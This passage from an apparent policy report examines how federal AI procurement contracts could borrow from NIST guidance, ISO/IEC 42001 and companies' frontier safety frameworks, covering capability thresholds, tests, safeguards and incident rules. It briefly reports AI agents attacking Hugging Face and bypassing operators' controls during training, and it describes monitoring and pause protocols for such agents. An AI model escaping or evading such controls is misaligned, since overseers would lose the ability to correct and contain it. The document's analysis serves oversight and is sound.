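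The politics are difficult too. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes President Trump's anger over an €890 million fine the EU planned for Google under a different law. GSA's new AI clause already requires contractors to disclose changes they make to satisfy foreign governments, which could include changes the AI Office demands.

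A drafter can avoid most of this by copying the useful wording into the contract without referring to the Code or the AI Office. The federal requirement would then stay the same even if the EU revised the Code or interpreted it differently, and a US official would decide whether a supplier had met it. Whether a contract should also accept compliance with the Code itself is a separate decision.

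## NIST and ISO standards as benchmarks

Drafters who do not want to borrow wording from California or EU law can use technical standards, as federal contracts already do for cybersecurity. The main candidates are the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's draft guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Of the three, only ISO/IEC 42001 offers a route to certification, and none sets a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must act.

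### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023, after several rounds of public comment. It is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, so a bank that screens loan applications can use it as well as a frontier developer. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: make people accountable for AI risk and set policies for it
- Map: identify the risks of a system in the setting where people will use it
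- Measure: analyse and assess those risks
- Manage: decide which risks matter most and respond to them

Each function breaks down into outcomes, and the organisation decides how to reach them. For example, one outcome under Manage is that the organisation has determined whether development or deployment of the system should proceed. A developer could meet it with a two-line memo approving a release, because the framework doesn't specify what evidence the memo needs. The framework advises organisations to stop safely when a system presents catastrophic risks, but each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept.

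On its official web page, NIST describes the *AI Risk Management Framework* as "intended for voluntary use", and it offers no certificate for following it. A vendor can therefore claim that its practices "align with" the framework, and a contracting officer has no agreed way to test the claim. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI. The profile lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its risks and suggests actions to reduce them, but neither the profile nor the framework sets capability thresholds.

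NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) reports that the four functions will stay. NIST does not appear to have published a new version as of December 2026. In April it released a concept note for a separate profile to advise operators of critical infrastructure. Neither project seems likely to produce thresholds for frontier developers.

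### CSET's case for mandatory requirements and assessment

Schoemaker (2024) argued in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that contracts could not enforce the framework in this form. He thought NIST would have to revise the framework, or write a new standard, to include mandatory requirements and a way to assess them. Schoemaker, an Air Force major, wrote the paper as a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

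His model was federal cybersecurity. After Congress passed an information security law in 2002, NIST wrote one standard that sorts government systems into low, moderate and high impact, and another that sets minimum security requirements in 17 areas. A third document lists controls for meeting those requirements. An agency can use the three documents to work out what a particular system needs, and an assessor can check whether the system has it. The AI framework has neither risk levels nor minimum requirements.

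Without risk levels, the rules can be too strict for one system and too lenient for another. Schoemaker complained that OMB's guidance at the time required the same risk management for an AI-enabled assembly-line sorting arm as for an AI-enabled missile seeker. OMB has since replaced that guidance, but NIST doesn't appear to have written the mandatory standard he wanted.

Schoemaker also warned against relying on suppliers' own claims of compliance. The Pentagon at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit of nine of them found that many required controls were missing, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 percent claimed to comply based on a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. Schoemaker still opposed auditing every supplier, because the Pentagon put the annual cost of assessment and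 certification at about $37,000 per company, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. He would reserve audits for the riskier systems and leave the final decision to the government.

Schoemaker is right about the framework, but mandatory wording alone would not be enough to address severe AI risk. An assessor can check whether a login requires a second form of identification, but there is no settled test for dangerous capabilities, so a frontier clause would also have to specify one. A proper assessment of a frontier model would cost far more than $37,000, though most frontier developers could afford it.

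### How GSA uses the framework's Appendix A

GSA's 2026 AI clause uses the NIST framework much more narrowly. According to Legal 500, it uses Appendix A, which describes the tasks that people and companies perform on an AI system, to identify the subcontractors that must take on some of the clause's duties. They are the ones that handle government data while doing AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring. For instance, the clause would cover a company that hosts a model and processes an agency's prompts, but not one that cleans the data centre.

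The contractor must also check that these subcontractors can handle government data. It can rely on their attestations or on existing audit and certification materials. Because this check covers only data handling, a subcontractor could pass it without achieving any of the framework's outcomes.

GSA's approach works because an official can apply a list of tasks without judging how well anyone performs them. A framework clause could use the same list to define who counts as the developer. It would have to drop the condition about government data, or it would miss a developer whose model runs on an integrator's servers. The drafter should cite version 1.0, because the revision could change the appendix.

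### NIST AI 800-1 on misuse risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, is much closer to a frontier safety framework. The institute was part of NIST and later became CAISI. It wrote the guidelines mainly for the original developers of dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The guidelines have seven objectives:

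1. Identify potential misuse risk
2. Plan to manage it
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary
4. Measure the misuse risk of releasing the model
5. Reduce that risk before release
6. Monitor and respond to misuse
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk

For each objective, the draft suggests practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and documents that would show whether the developer did so.

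Before training a model, a developer worried about biological weapons would study how people have misused similar models and write a threat profile. The profile would identify who might misuse the new model, what tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with and what harm could result. The developer would then estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm, counting only the risk the model adds beyond what an attacker could already do with other tools. Next, it would plan safeguards for the capabilities it expects. After training, it would test those capabilities, have a red team attack the safeguards and use the results to decide whether to release the model.

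The suggested documentation is the most useful part for a contract. For tests of what the model can do, it includes:

- the tasks used for each threat profile, the results and a representative sample of the test data
- a description of each method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it
- an analysis of how the tests relate to the risk, including their limitations

For each red-team exercise, the developer would record the team's goal and expertise, and the time, resources and access it had. A contracting officer could check that every item was included, and a technical reviewer could rerun a test or notice that a red team had only two days. The statement "We tested the model for biological risk and it did not reach our threshold" would provide almost none of this information.

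Conformity with the guidelines as a whole is harder to test because they are voluntary and many recommendations begin with "consider". Developers may also choose other practices that they think achieve the same objective. The draft suggests that they document these alternatives in similar detail and explain why they work at least as well. A contract could require that explanation, so that developers could adopt better testing methods but would still have to provide evidence.

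The guidelines have two large gaps on severe risks. First, they suggest that a developer document its criteria for matching safeguards to capabilities, but they don't set the capability level that should trigger a safeguard. Second, their clearest advice on halting development is limited to theft. Under that advice, a developer that depends on keeping a model confidential should adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk of unauthorised access has increased, until it has that risk under control.

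The guidelines also cover only deliberate misuse. They would not cover an AI agent that escaped its operators' control without a human attacker, so they would probably not have applied to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have since addressed part of this gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes their ten practices, also voluntary, for incidents in which agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation.

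### Whether AI 800-1 is still a draft

NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-1. It published the second draft in January 2025 under an executive order that President Trump revoked within days, and the comment period closed that March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a timeline of AI 800-1, recorded no final version as of December 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) still listed the second draft in March 2026, but NIST had last updated that page in January 2025, so the listing is weak evidence.

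In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. CAISI has become CAISSI for the same reason. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when a model helps them, so the draft covers the same kind of measurement as the fourth objective of AI 800-1. It is unclear whether NIST intends the draft to replace AI 800-1 or only to add to it.

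Another draft in the older series, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, according to ExecutiveGov. It could help a reviewer judge a test, but it doesn't replace a guide to managing misuse.

As with the state laws and the EU Code, a drafter should copy the useful items into the contract rather than cite the NIST draft, because NIST could change or withdraw it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

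The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records that a company uses to control its AI work. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the standard requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

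The company first chooses the scope, which may be one product or most of its business. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a guide to the standard, explains that the company then writes a Statement of Applicability declaring which of 38 listed controls apply. A private certification body, itself subject to a companion standard since 2025, samples evidence that the system works in practice. Another guide, *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), lists the main items auditors examine, including the Statement of Applicability, internal audit reports and assessments of each AI system's impact. Certification follows a three-year cycle with surveillance audits in between, and an AI incident may lead to an extra audit.

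An outsider can therefore test conformity, but only within the chosen scope. CEPA names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders, and adds that the first three have certified parts of their AI operations. Descriptions of the scope vary in detail:

- Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*.
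- Microsoft's certificate includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, and AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* reports plans to add other products, such as GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry.
- OpenAI's certificate covers its consumer and business AI products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, a vendor's blog post that cites OpenAI's security page.
- Anthropic describes its certified system in terms of policies, testing, transparency and oversight.

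CEPA's examples don't include Meta or xAI, though CEPA doesn't claim its list is complete. An agency should ask for both the certificate and the Statement of Applicability, because a certificate for a chatbot may not cover the research team that trains and tests the next model.

### A valid certificate without a biological threshold

A developer might hold a certificate that covers its chatbot and the models behind it. In its risk register, a list of identified risks and responses, the developer might rate the harm from biological weapons as severe but unlikely and make the head of safety responsible for that risk. Its listed safeguards would be training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring accounts for suspicious use. A committee would review the entry every three months.

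The auditor reads the entry, checks the committee's minutes and confirms that someone monitors the accounts. The developer has identified a risk, assigned responsibility, applied safeguards and reviewed the results, so the auditor correctly issues the certificate.

The developer then trains a better model. In the developer's own tests, novices got 20 percent of the steps in a laboratory plan right with the old model and 60 percent with the new one. The committee discusses the increase, records its view that the existing safeguards are sufficient and approves the release. At the next surveillance audit, the auditor finds that the committee met on time, considered the evidence and documented its decision, so the certificate is still correct.

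But the developer never decided what score would require stronger safeguards or stop a release. The standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", as Google Cloud puts it, so a developer can have a sound system for managing biological risk without a capability threshold. An auditor might question the committee's reasoning, particularly if the developer had ignored its own criteria for accepting risk. But if those criteria were vague, the auditor would have little to compare the decision with.

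A contract can fix this by requiring the threshold separately. Suppose the developer adds a rule to its procedures that any model scoring above 50 percent must have stronger filters before release. An auditor who samples a release decision can then check whether the developer followed the rule, and the certificate would give the agency some evidence of compliance. An adequacy review would still be needed to judge whether 50 percent was a sensible threshold.

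### Which document suits which part of a contract

| Part of the contract | Most useful document | What the drafter must add |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the developer and other suppliers | Appendix A of the NIST framework | A fixed version, and no condition about government data |
| Evidence from tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse | AI 800-1 | A duty to provide the evidence, and equivalent tests for loss of control |
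| Evidence that the company runs its own procedures | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A scope that includes the model on offer and the teams that test it |
| Capability thresholds and a bar on delivery without safeguards | None of the three | The whole requirement |

The four functions of the NIST framework are too general to serve as acceptance criteria, the tests the government uses to accept or reject what a contractor delivers. The functions may still help an agency organise its own oversight of a model it has bought.

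An ISO certificate would usually be better as a factor for comparing bids than as a minimum requirement. CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, and a company without a certificate could still have stricter biological thresholds than one that has it. An agency worried about severe risks should prefer the test records that AI 800-1 describes to a certificate.

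## Writing the list of minimum elements

A drafter doesn't have to write most of the list from scratch. For many elements, at least one developer has already published wording firm enough to borrow, though no developer has done so for all of them.

### What published frameworks contain

The evidence for this comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The study scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped under four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. The score on each criterion could range from 0 percent, if the framework didn't mention the matter, to 100 percent. A statement that the company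 "may" do something scored lower than a statement that it will.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best-scoring wording on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The weakest areas were quite specific:

- Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for dangers outside their existing risk categories.
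- All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.
- The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

The researchers deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't mean it is a third of the way to safety. They scored what companies had written, and a company could score well with thresholds that were far too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores are becoming outdated, too. Anthropic's is for a May 2025 version, from before it removed its promise to pause, and OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU Code.

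For a drafter, the individual criteria are more useful than the totals, because the researchers quoted the wording behind each score.

### Risk domains and capability thresholds

A developer has little reason to test for a danger that its framework leaves out, so the list should start with risk domains. Most of the twelve companies tracked two to four domains, and few explained why they left others out. A strong clause would name the domains instead of requiring only that a framework address "severe risks, such as cyberattacks". It would list these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and automated AI research. It would also require the developer to give a written reason if it believes one of them doesn't apply to its model, and to search every year for dangers the list misses.

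Harmful manipulation is a harder case. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the EU Code both include it, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) calls the company's approach exploratory and sets no detailed tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. That seems reasonable, and a contract could accept a monitoring plan for this domain in place of a threshold.

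Each of the other domains needs a threshold. The SaferAI researchers compared two editions of Google DeepMind's framework and showed that it has published both a fairly strong and a weak version of the same threshold. The earlier edition set the threshold for automated research at a substantial acceleration over the rates of 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The later edition refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". An outsider could at least try to calculate whether a model had doubled the pace of research, but would have to ask Google what the later wording means.

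OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is more precise. One of its two tests is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. A contract should require thresholds of this kind, with an observable task or quantity and a baseline for comparison. The developer should also justify where it sets each threshold, as under the EU Code.

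### Tests and safeguards

The wording on tests varies just as much. OpenAI's newer framework promises "state-of-the-art evaluations", which gives a contracting officer nothing to check. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still active, is much better on this point. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best available tools, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

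A strong clause would require those conditions and make the developer state how long the testers work, how often they repeat the test, and why a low score means that the model lacks the ability. The last item matters because tests differ in what they can prove. OpenAI notes that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it. A framework should therefore state which results count as crossing the threshold, which count as staying below it, and what the developer does when the results are inconclusive.

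Anthropic and the South Korean company Naver had the best wording on repeating tests in the SaferAI study. Naver promised a new test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, while most companies promised no regular schedule. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so a drafter who wants that promise will have to write it from scratch.

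Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Cohere listed safeguards such as refusal training and output monitoring, but did not specify which ones applied at which level of capability. A developer could then implement every safeguard on its list at a strength suited to a much weaker model. A strong clause ties each safeguard to a capability threshold and sets a pass mark before testing, such as the share of attacks the safeguard must stop.

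No company's framework came close to this. OpenAI's older framework requires the company to identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it doesn't publish the numbers. The numbers matter because safeguards often fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time.

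The pass mark should apply to the whole product. In OpenAI's tests, its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused on its own 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests from testers trying to trick it, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. The model failed to refuse about one request in twelve, but OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring that might have caught those requests. An agency needs to know how well the model and these safeguards work together, and how hard the testers tried to defeat them.

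### Stopping, and models the developer uses itself

Only four of the twelve companies earned at least half marks for a policy of stopping when their safeguards fall short. xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which lets the company decide whether the condition has been met and whether to act. Meta's promise was firmer, but it applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a similar model, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique.

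A strong clause should bar developers from delivering a model without the safeguards its threshold requires. It should count an inconclusive test as crossing the threshold, as OpenAI says it has already done for some models. It should also cover models the agency is already using, because a developer may discover a dangerous ability months after delivery. SaferAI researchers noted that OpenAI's older framework doesn't address withdrawing a deployed model. Sudden withdrawal could disrupt an agency nearly as much as an attack, so the framework should describe a restricted mode that keeps essential work going.

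The list needs a separate element for internal use, because the attack on Hugging Face came from models under test that no customer could buy. OpenAI's newer framework covers released models and, "in some cases," models that the company uses internally. That internal coverage is weak because OpenAI decides which cases count.

OpenAI adopted much stronger rules after the attack. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

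A drafter could copy almost all of this, replacing "expected to" with "must". However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. To keep the duty clearly connected to the purchase, the contract could apply it only to models from the same family as the one the agency is buying and to any model with access to the agency's data or systems.

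### Weight security and incident response

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. xAI's framework stated that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details. OpenAI's newer framework is more detailed and lists measures such as encryption, constant monitoring and approval by several people, but it uses SB 53's ambiguous phrase "unreleased model weights".

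The best wording comes from G42 and Amazon. G42 named the attackers it meant to keep out, including criminals and state-backed groups, and aimed to make theft "highly unlikely". Amazon spent nearly three pages on its controls and named the encryption standards it used. A contract should require both kinds of detail, so that the framework shows which attackers the developer aims to stop and how it will stop them. It should also require an independent attempt to break in.

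It is easy to write a vague incident response clause. In its newer framework, OpenAI promises that response teams will investigate and "if necessary" act, and that it will report to authorities "within the required deadlines". That may be enough where a law sets the deadlines, but a contract has to set its own. A strong clause would list what counts as an incident, such as theft of weights, a safeguard that fails in use, or an AI agent that acts outside its permitted scope. It would state who must tell the contracting officer and how soon, and who has authority to shut the model down at night or on a weekend. Nvidia's framework also includes regular safety drills, which are worth copying because plans that nobody has practised often fail when needed.

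### The responsible officer and changes to the framework

Of the companies in the SaferAI study, only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions on training and release and made sure the policy had enough resources. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that would review its decisions, but the later edition mentions only an "appropriate governance function". An agency couldn't tell from that phrase who had approved a risky release.

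The responsible officer needs authority as well as a title. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. A strong clause would require each release to the government to be approved by a named officer who doesn't run the product's development or sales. If someone more senior overrules the officer, the developer should have to tell the agency and explain why.

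The element on changes should cover timing as well as notice. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. xAI had released Grok 4 the month before, and the SaferAI study reports that the model's cyber abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons to drop the thresholds, but it didn't publish any, so an outsider can't tell.

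The clause on updates should require the developer to provide a marked copy of any changes to its framework, with a reason for each, before they take effect. A clause that lets the developer update the framework "as appropriate" is too weak. When a threshold changes, the developer should also have to report the current model's results against both the old threshold and the new one. The developer could then still correct a badly chosen threshold, but it couldn't hide that its latest model had crossed the old one.

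### The offensive cyber threshold in full

Offensive cyber capability is a good element to examine in detail because developers have published many thresholds for it and one has now been tested in practice.

Most published cyber thresholds are variations on two capabilities, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. The model can either significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carry out an entire attack without human help. Amazon's threshold, for example, concerns a moderately skilled person who uses the model to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Meta's first cyber threshold is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

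The companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or what makes a target well protected. Their thresholds also generally do not cover highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although the forum acknowledges that these attackers could do the most harm. Such attackers include foreign intelligence services, which a federal contract has to consider.

OpenAI's highest cyber level, Critical, is one of the more specific thresholds. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

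On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first suggested that Astra might have reached this level, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level. The decision shows that even a fairly good threshold can leave much undecided.

| Question | Settled in the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in August and September 2026 |
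|---|---|---|
| Which abilities count? | Two written conditions | Used the same conditions |
| How many systems must the model break into? | "Many", with no number | Relied on expert tests against a browser and an operating system, together with benchmarks |
| Which tests decide? | None by name. OpenAI would use "holistic judgment" | Chose the tests, and built a new one when it distrusted an old one |
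| What must stop? | "Further development", until OpenAI had specified safeguards for this level | Paused the Astra work that didn't meet new security controls, and let the rest continue |
| Which safeguards are enough? | Not specified for this level | Wrote new requirements, then judged that Astra's safeguards met the standard for release |

The threshold did settle part of what OpenAI had to do, because OpenAI had publicly committed to protecting a Critical model during development as well as after release. When it suspected it had such a model, it announced this within a day. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It is hard to know how much the threshold caused these actions, because the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in some frontier training partly to that attack.

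The instruction to halt was the least clear part. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the missing safeguards, so work that met them could continue. A critic could reply that the framework required a full halt until OpenAI had written a proper standard. A contracting officer would have had no way to decide which interpretation was right.

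The boundary between Critical and High, the level just below it, was also unclear. In a post about cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as including models that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The difference between the two levels therefore depends largely on how many systems the model can break into and how much human help it needs, and OpenAI had not quantified either.

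A contract could settle most of these questions in advance. The numbers below are illustrations, and a technical expert would have to choose the real ones.

1. **Capability.** The model finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks, with no person guiding the steps, in two of five kinds of fully updated system: a browser, an operating system, a firewall, a cloud server and an industrial controller.
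2. **Help for skilled attackers.** Alternatively, experienced professionals who use the model break into a test network in half the time they need without it.
3. **Test.** Testers have at least 20 working days, a version of the model with its refusals removed, and targets that the model can't have seen in training.
4. **Margin.** One success out of five, or a result that the testers can't interpret, counts as crossing the threshold.
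5. **Supply.** The developer doesn't supply the model to the government until its safeguards have passed a test with a pass mark set beforehand. Vetted federal defenders may have earlier access in an isolated environment.
6. **Development.** From the day of the crossing, any work that lets the model use tools stops unless it is isolated from the internet and monitored. The framework lists those controls before the test takes place.
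7. **Notice.** The developer tells the contracting officer within two working days.

By OpenAI's account, Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It would have crossed this threshold if it built them without guidance. The margin would probably have triggered the duties on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, instead of on 1 September. Astra was not yet on sale, so the delivery rule would have made little difference in those weeks, but the officer could have asked which Astra work was continuing and checked it against existing controls.

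The exception for defenders matters because the ability that helps an attacker break in also helps an agency find its own security flaws first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. An agency should ask how to restart a task that the safeguards have interrupted.

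### Whether a fixed list would freeze the science

The main objection to a list of minimum elements is that it turns current guesses into obligations. The evidence gives this objection real weight. The Frontier Model Forum still lists as open questions how much evidence it should take to show that a threshold has been crossed and how test results translate into real risk. Bengio and colleagues describe important gaps in knowledge of how well safeguards work outside the laboratory.

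A test can quickly become useless. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. If a contract had set its threshold at a score on the original test, the developer would have had to keep running that test after it stopped measuring anything useful.

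But the objection applies to only part of the list. Naming a responsible officer or sending an agency a marked copy of the changes doesn't require better science. The SaferAI scores fit this distinction. On governance, the best available wording would have scored 75 percent, while the median company scored 20 percent, which suggests that good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. On analysing risk, the best wording would have scored only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well. A drafter can therefore be strict about officers, notice, incidents and changes, but should allow more flexibility on tests and safeguards.

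A contract can leave room for better tests by fixing the outcome and letting the developer choose how to demonstrate it. For example, the contract could state that the model must not enable a certain kind of attack. This wording stays useful as tests change, but it easily becomes vague, as in "risks remain acceptable." The cyber clause avoids this by naming the kinds of system the model must not be able to break into, without naming a benchmark. The developer can switch to a better test if the developer shows that it is at least as hard as the old one.

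Another answer is to revise the list on a schedule. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes scheduled revision and would also end its whole plan after nine years unless Congress renewed it. For a contract, even a yearly cycle may be too slow. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical in September. The contract should therefore also require a review after certain events, such as a serious incident, a model that reaches a new threshold, or a test on which models now score close to the maximum. METR's template framework has a section for such triggers. If the original contract sets out how to revise the test details, the agency is less likely to have to renegotiate the whole agreement each time.

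The developer could also depart from an element if it gives a written reason, much as NIST's draft guidelines on misuse allow. This would let a developer use a better method that the government hasn't heard of yet. The danger is that developers will depart from any element they find inconvenient. A useful model for limiting this is the rule in OpenAI's older framework for lowering safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may lower them only if it has confirmed the facts, the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

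A federal clause should drop the reference to competitors but keep strict conditions. The developer would have to give its reason and its evidence for the substitute before relying on it. Permission would expire after six months unless the agency renewed it, so that a temporary exception didn't become permanent. The developer could use it to change a test, a testing interval or a type of safeguard, but not to remove a threshold, supply a model before its safeguards had passed, or avoid telling the agency about an incident.

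## Accepting compliance with another law or code in place of the federal list

Many developers that would have to satisfy a federal list already write frameworks for California or the EU. An equivalence clause lets an agency accept those frameworks as meeting some or all of its own requirements. For example, a developer that has given the EU's AI Office a measurable cyber threshold could submit the same pages to the agency.

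The main argument for accepting compliance with another law or code is cost. A developer that sells in California, in Europe and to federal agencies might otherwise keep three frameworks, each with its own approvals and updates. OpenAI (2025) argued that large firms can absorb the cost of overlapping rules but that young companies often can't.

A single document may also be safer. If three frameworks set different cyber thresholds, engineers have to work out which one applies when a test result falls between them, and someone in a hurry to release the model can pick the most convenient one. OpenAI's newer framework already serves both California and the EU. In June 2026, OpenAI called for common audit standards so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions.

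The risk is that the agency accepts a weaker promise than it would have demanded, or one that nobody checks. The size of that risk depends mostly on the drafting.

### California's deference to federal incident rules

SB 53 has a narrow equivalence clause that lets California accept federal rules. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California.

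A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares that intention to the office. It then satisfies California's incident-reporting section to the extent it satisfies the federal rule, and any failure to meet the federal rule violates SB 53. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

Suppose the office designated a federal rule with a 72-hour reporting deadline. A developer that had opted in and reported on the fifth day would have violated California law, even though California's own deadline is 15 days. Guidance is normally not binding, but it would likewise bind a developer that had chosen to rely on it.

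The provision covers only incident reports, so a federal contractor would still need a framework that satisfies SB 53. A term in a single solicitation probably couldn't be designated, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. A standard clause in the FAR or GSAR might qualify, but GSA's current AI clause is a poor candidate because its incident reports concern government data, not catastrophic risk.

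The rule on breach is the part most worth copying. If a federal contract accepted the EU Code without a similar rule, a developer could break the Code and have no liability to the agency while EU regulators decided whether to act.

### "Equivalent" at the Defense Department

The Defense Department required "equivalent" security in a contract clause before it had settled what a supplier must do to prove equivalence. The clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, applies when a contractor wants to keep sensitive defence information with an outside cloud provider. Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* explains that the contractor must ensure the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, a set of controls for federal cloud services. Without a standard of proof, one contractor could rely on a provider's assurances while another paid for an outside assessment.

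The department set that standard in a memo dated 21 December 2023, according to Inside Defense's *DOD memo on FedRAMP equivalency requirements for the CMMC program* (2024). The cloud service had to meet all 323 controls with no findings against it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and an assessor recognised by FedRAMP had to confirm this. The provider also had to give the contractor its security plan, the assessment plan and the assessor's report. The National Law Review reported that the service did not count as equivalent until the provider had fixed every weakness the assessor left on the list of items to fix. ExecutiveGov reported that the assessment was to be repeated every year and that a Defense Department assessment centre would review the evidence.

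This was stricter than FedRAMP. JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors* notes that an agency can authorise a cloud service through FedRAMP that misses some controls if the agency accepts the risk. A service that met 322 of the 323 controls could therefore get authorisation but could not count as equivalent to an authorised service.

The memo also made the contractor the "approver" of the cloud service and responsible for reporting a compromise, according to passages quoted in Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo*. A large defence company may have the staff for this, but a company that resells a frontier model usually won't know enough to judge the developer's biological tests. A framework clause therefore shouldn't leave the contractor to judge equivalence.

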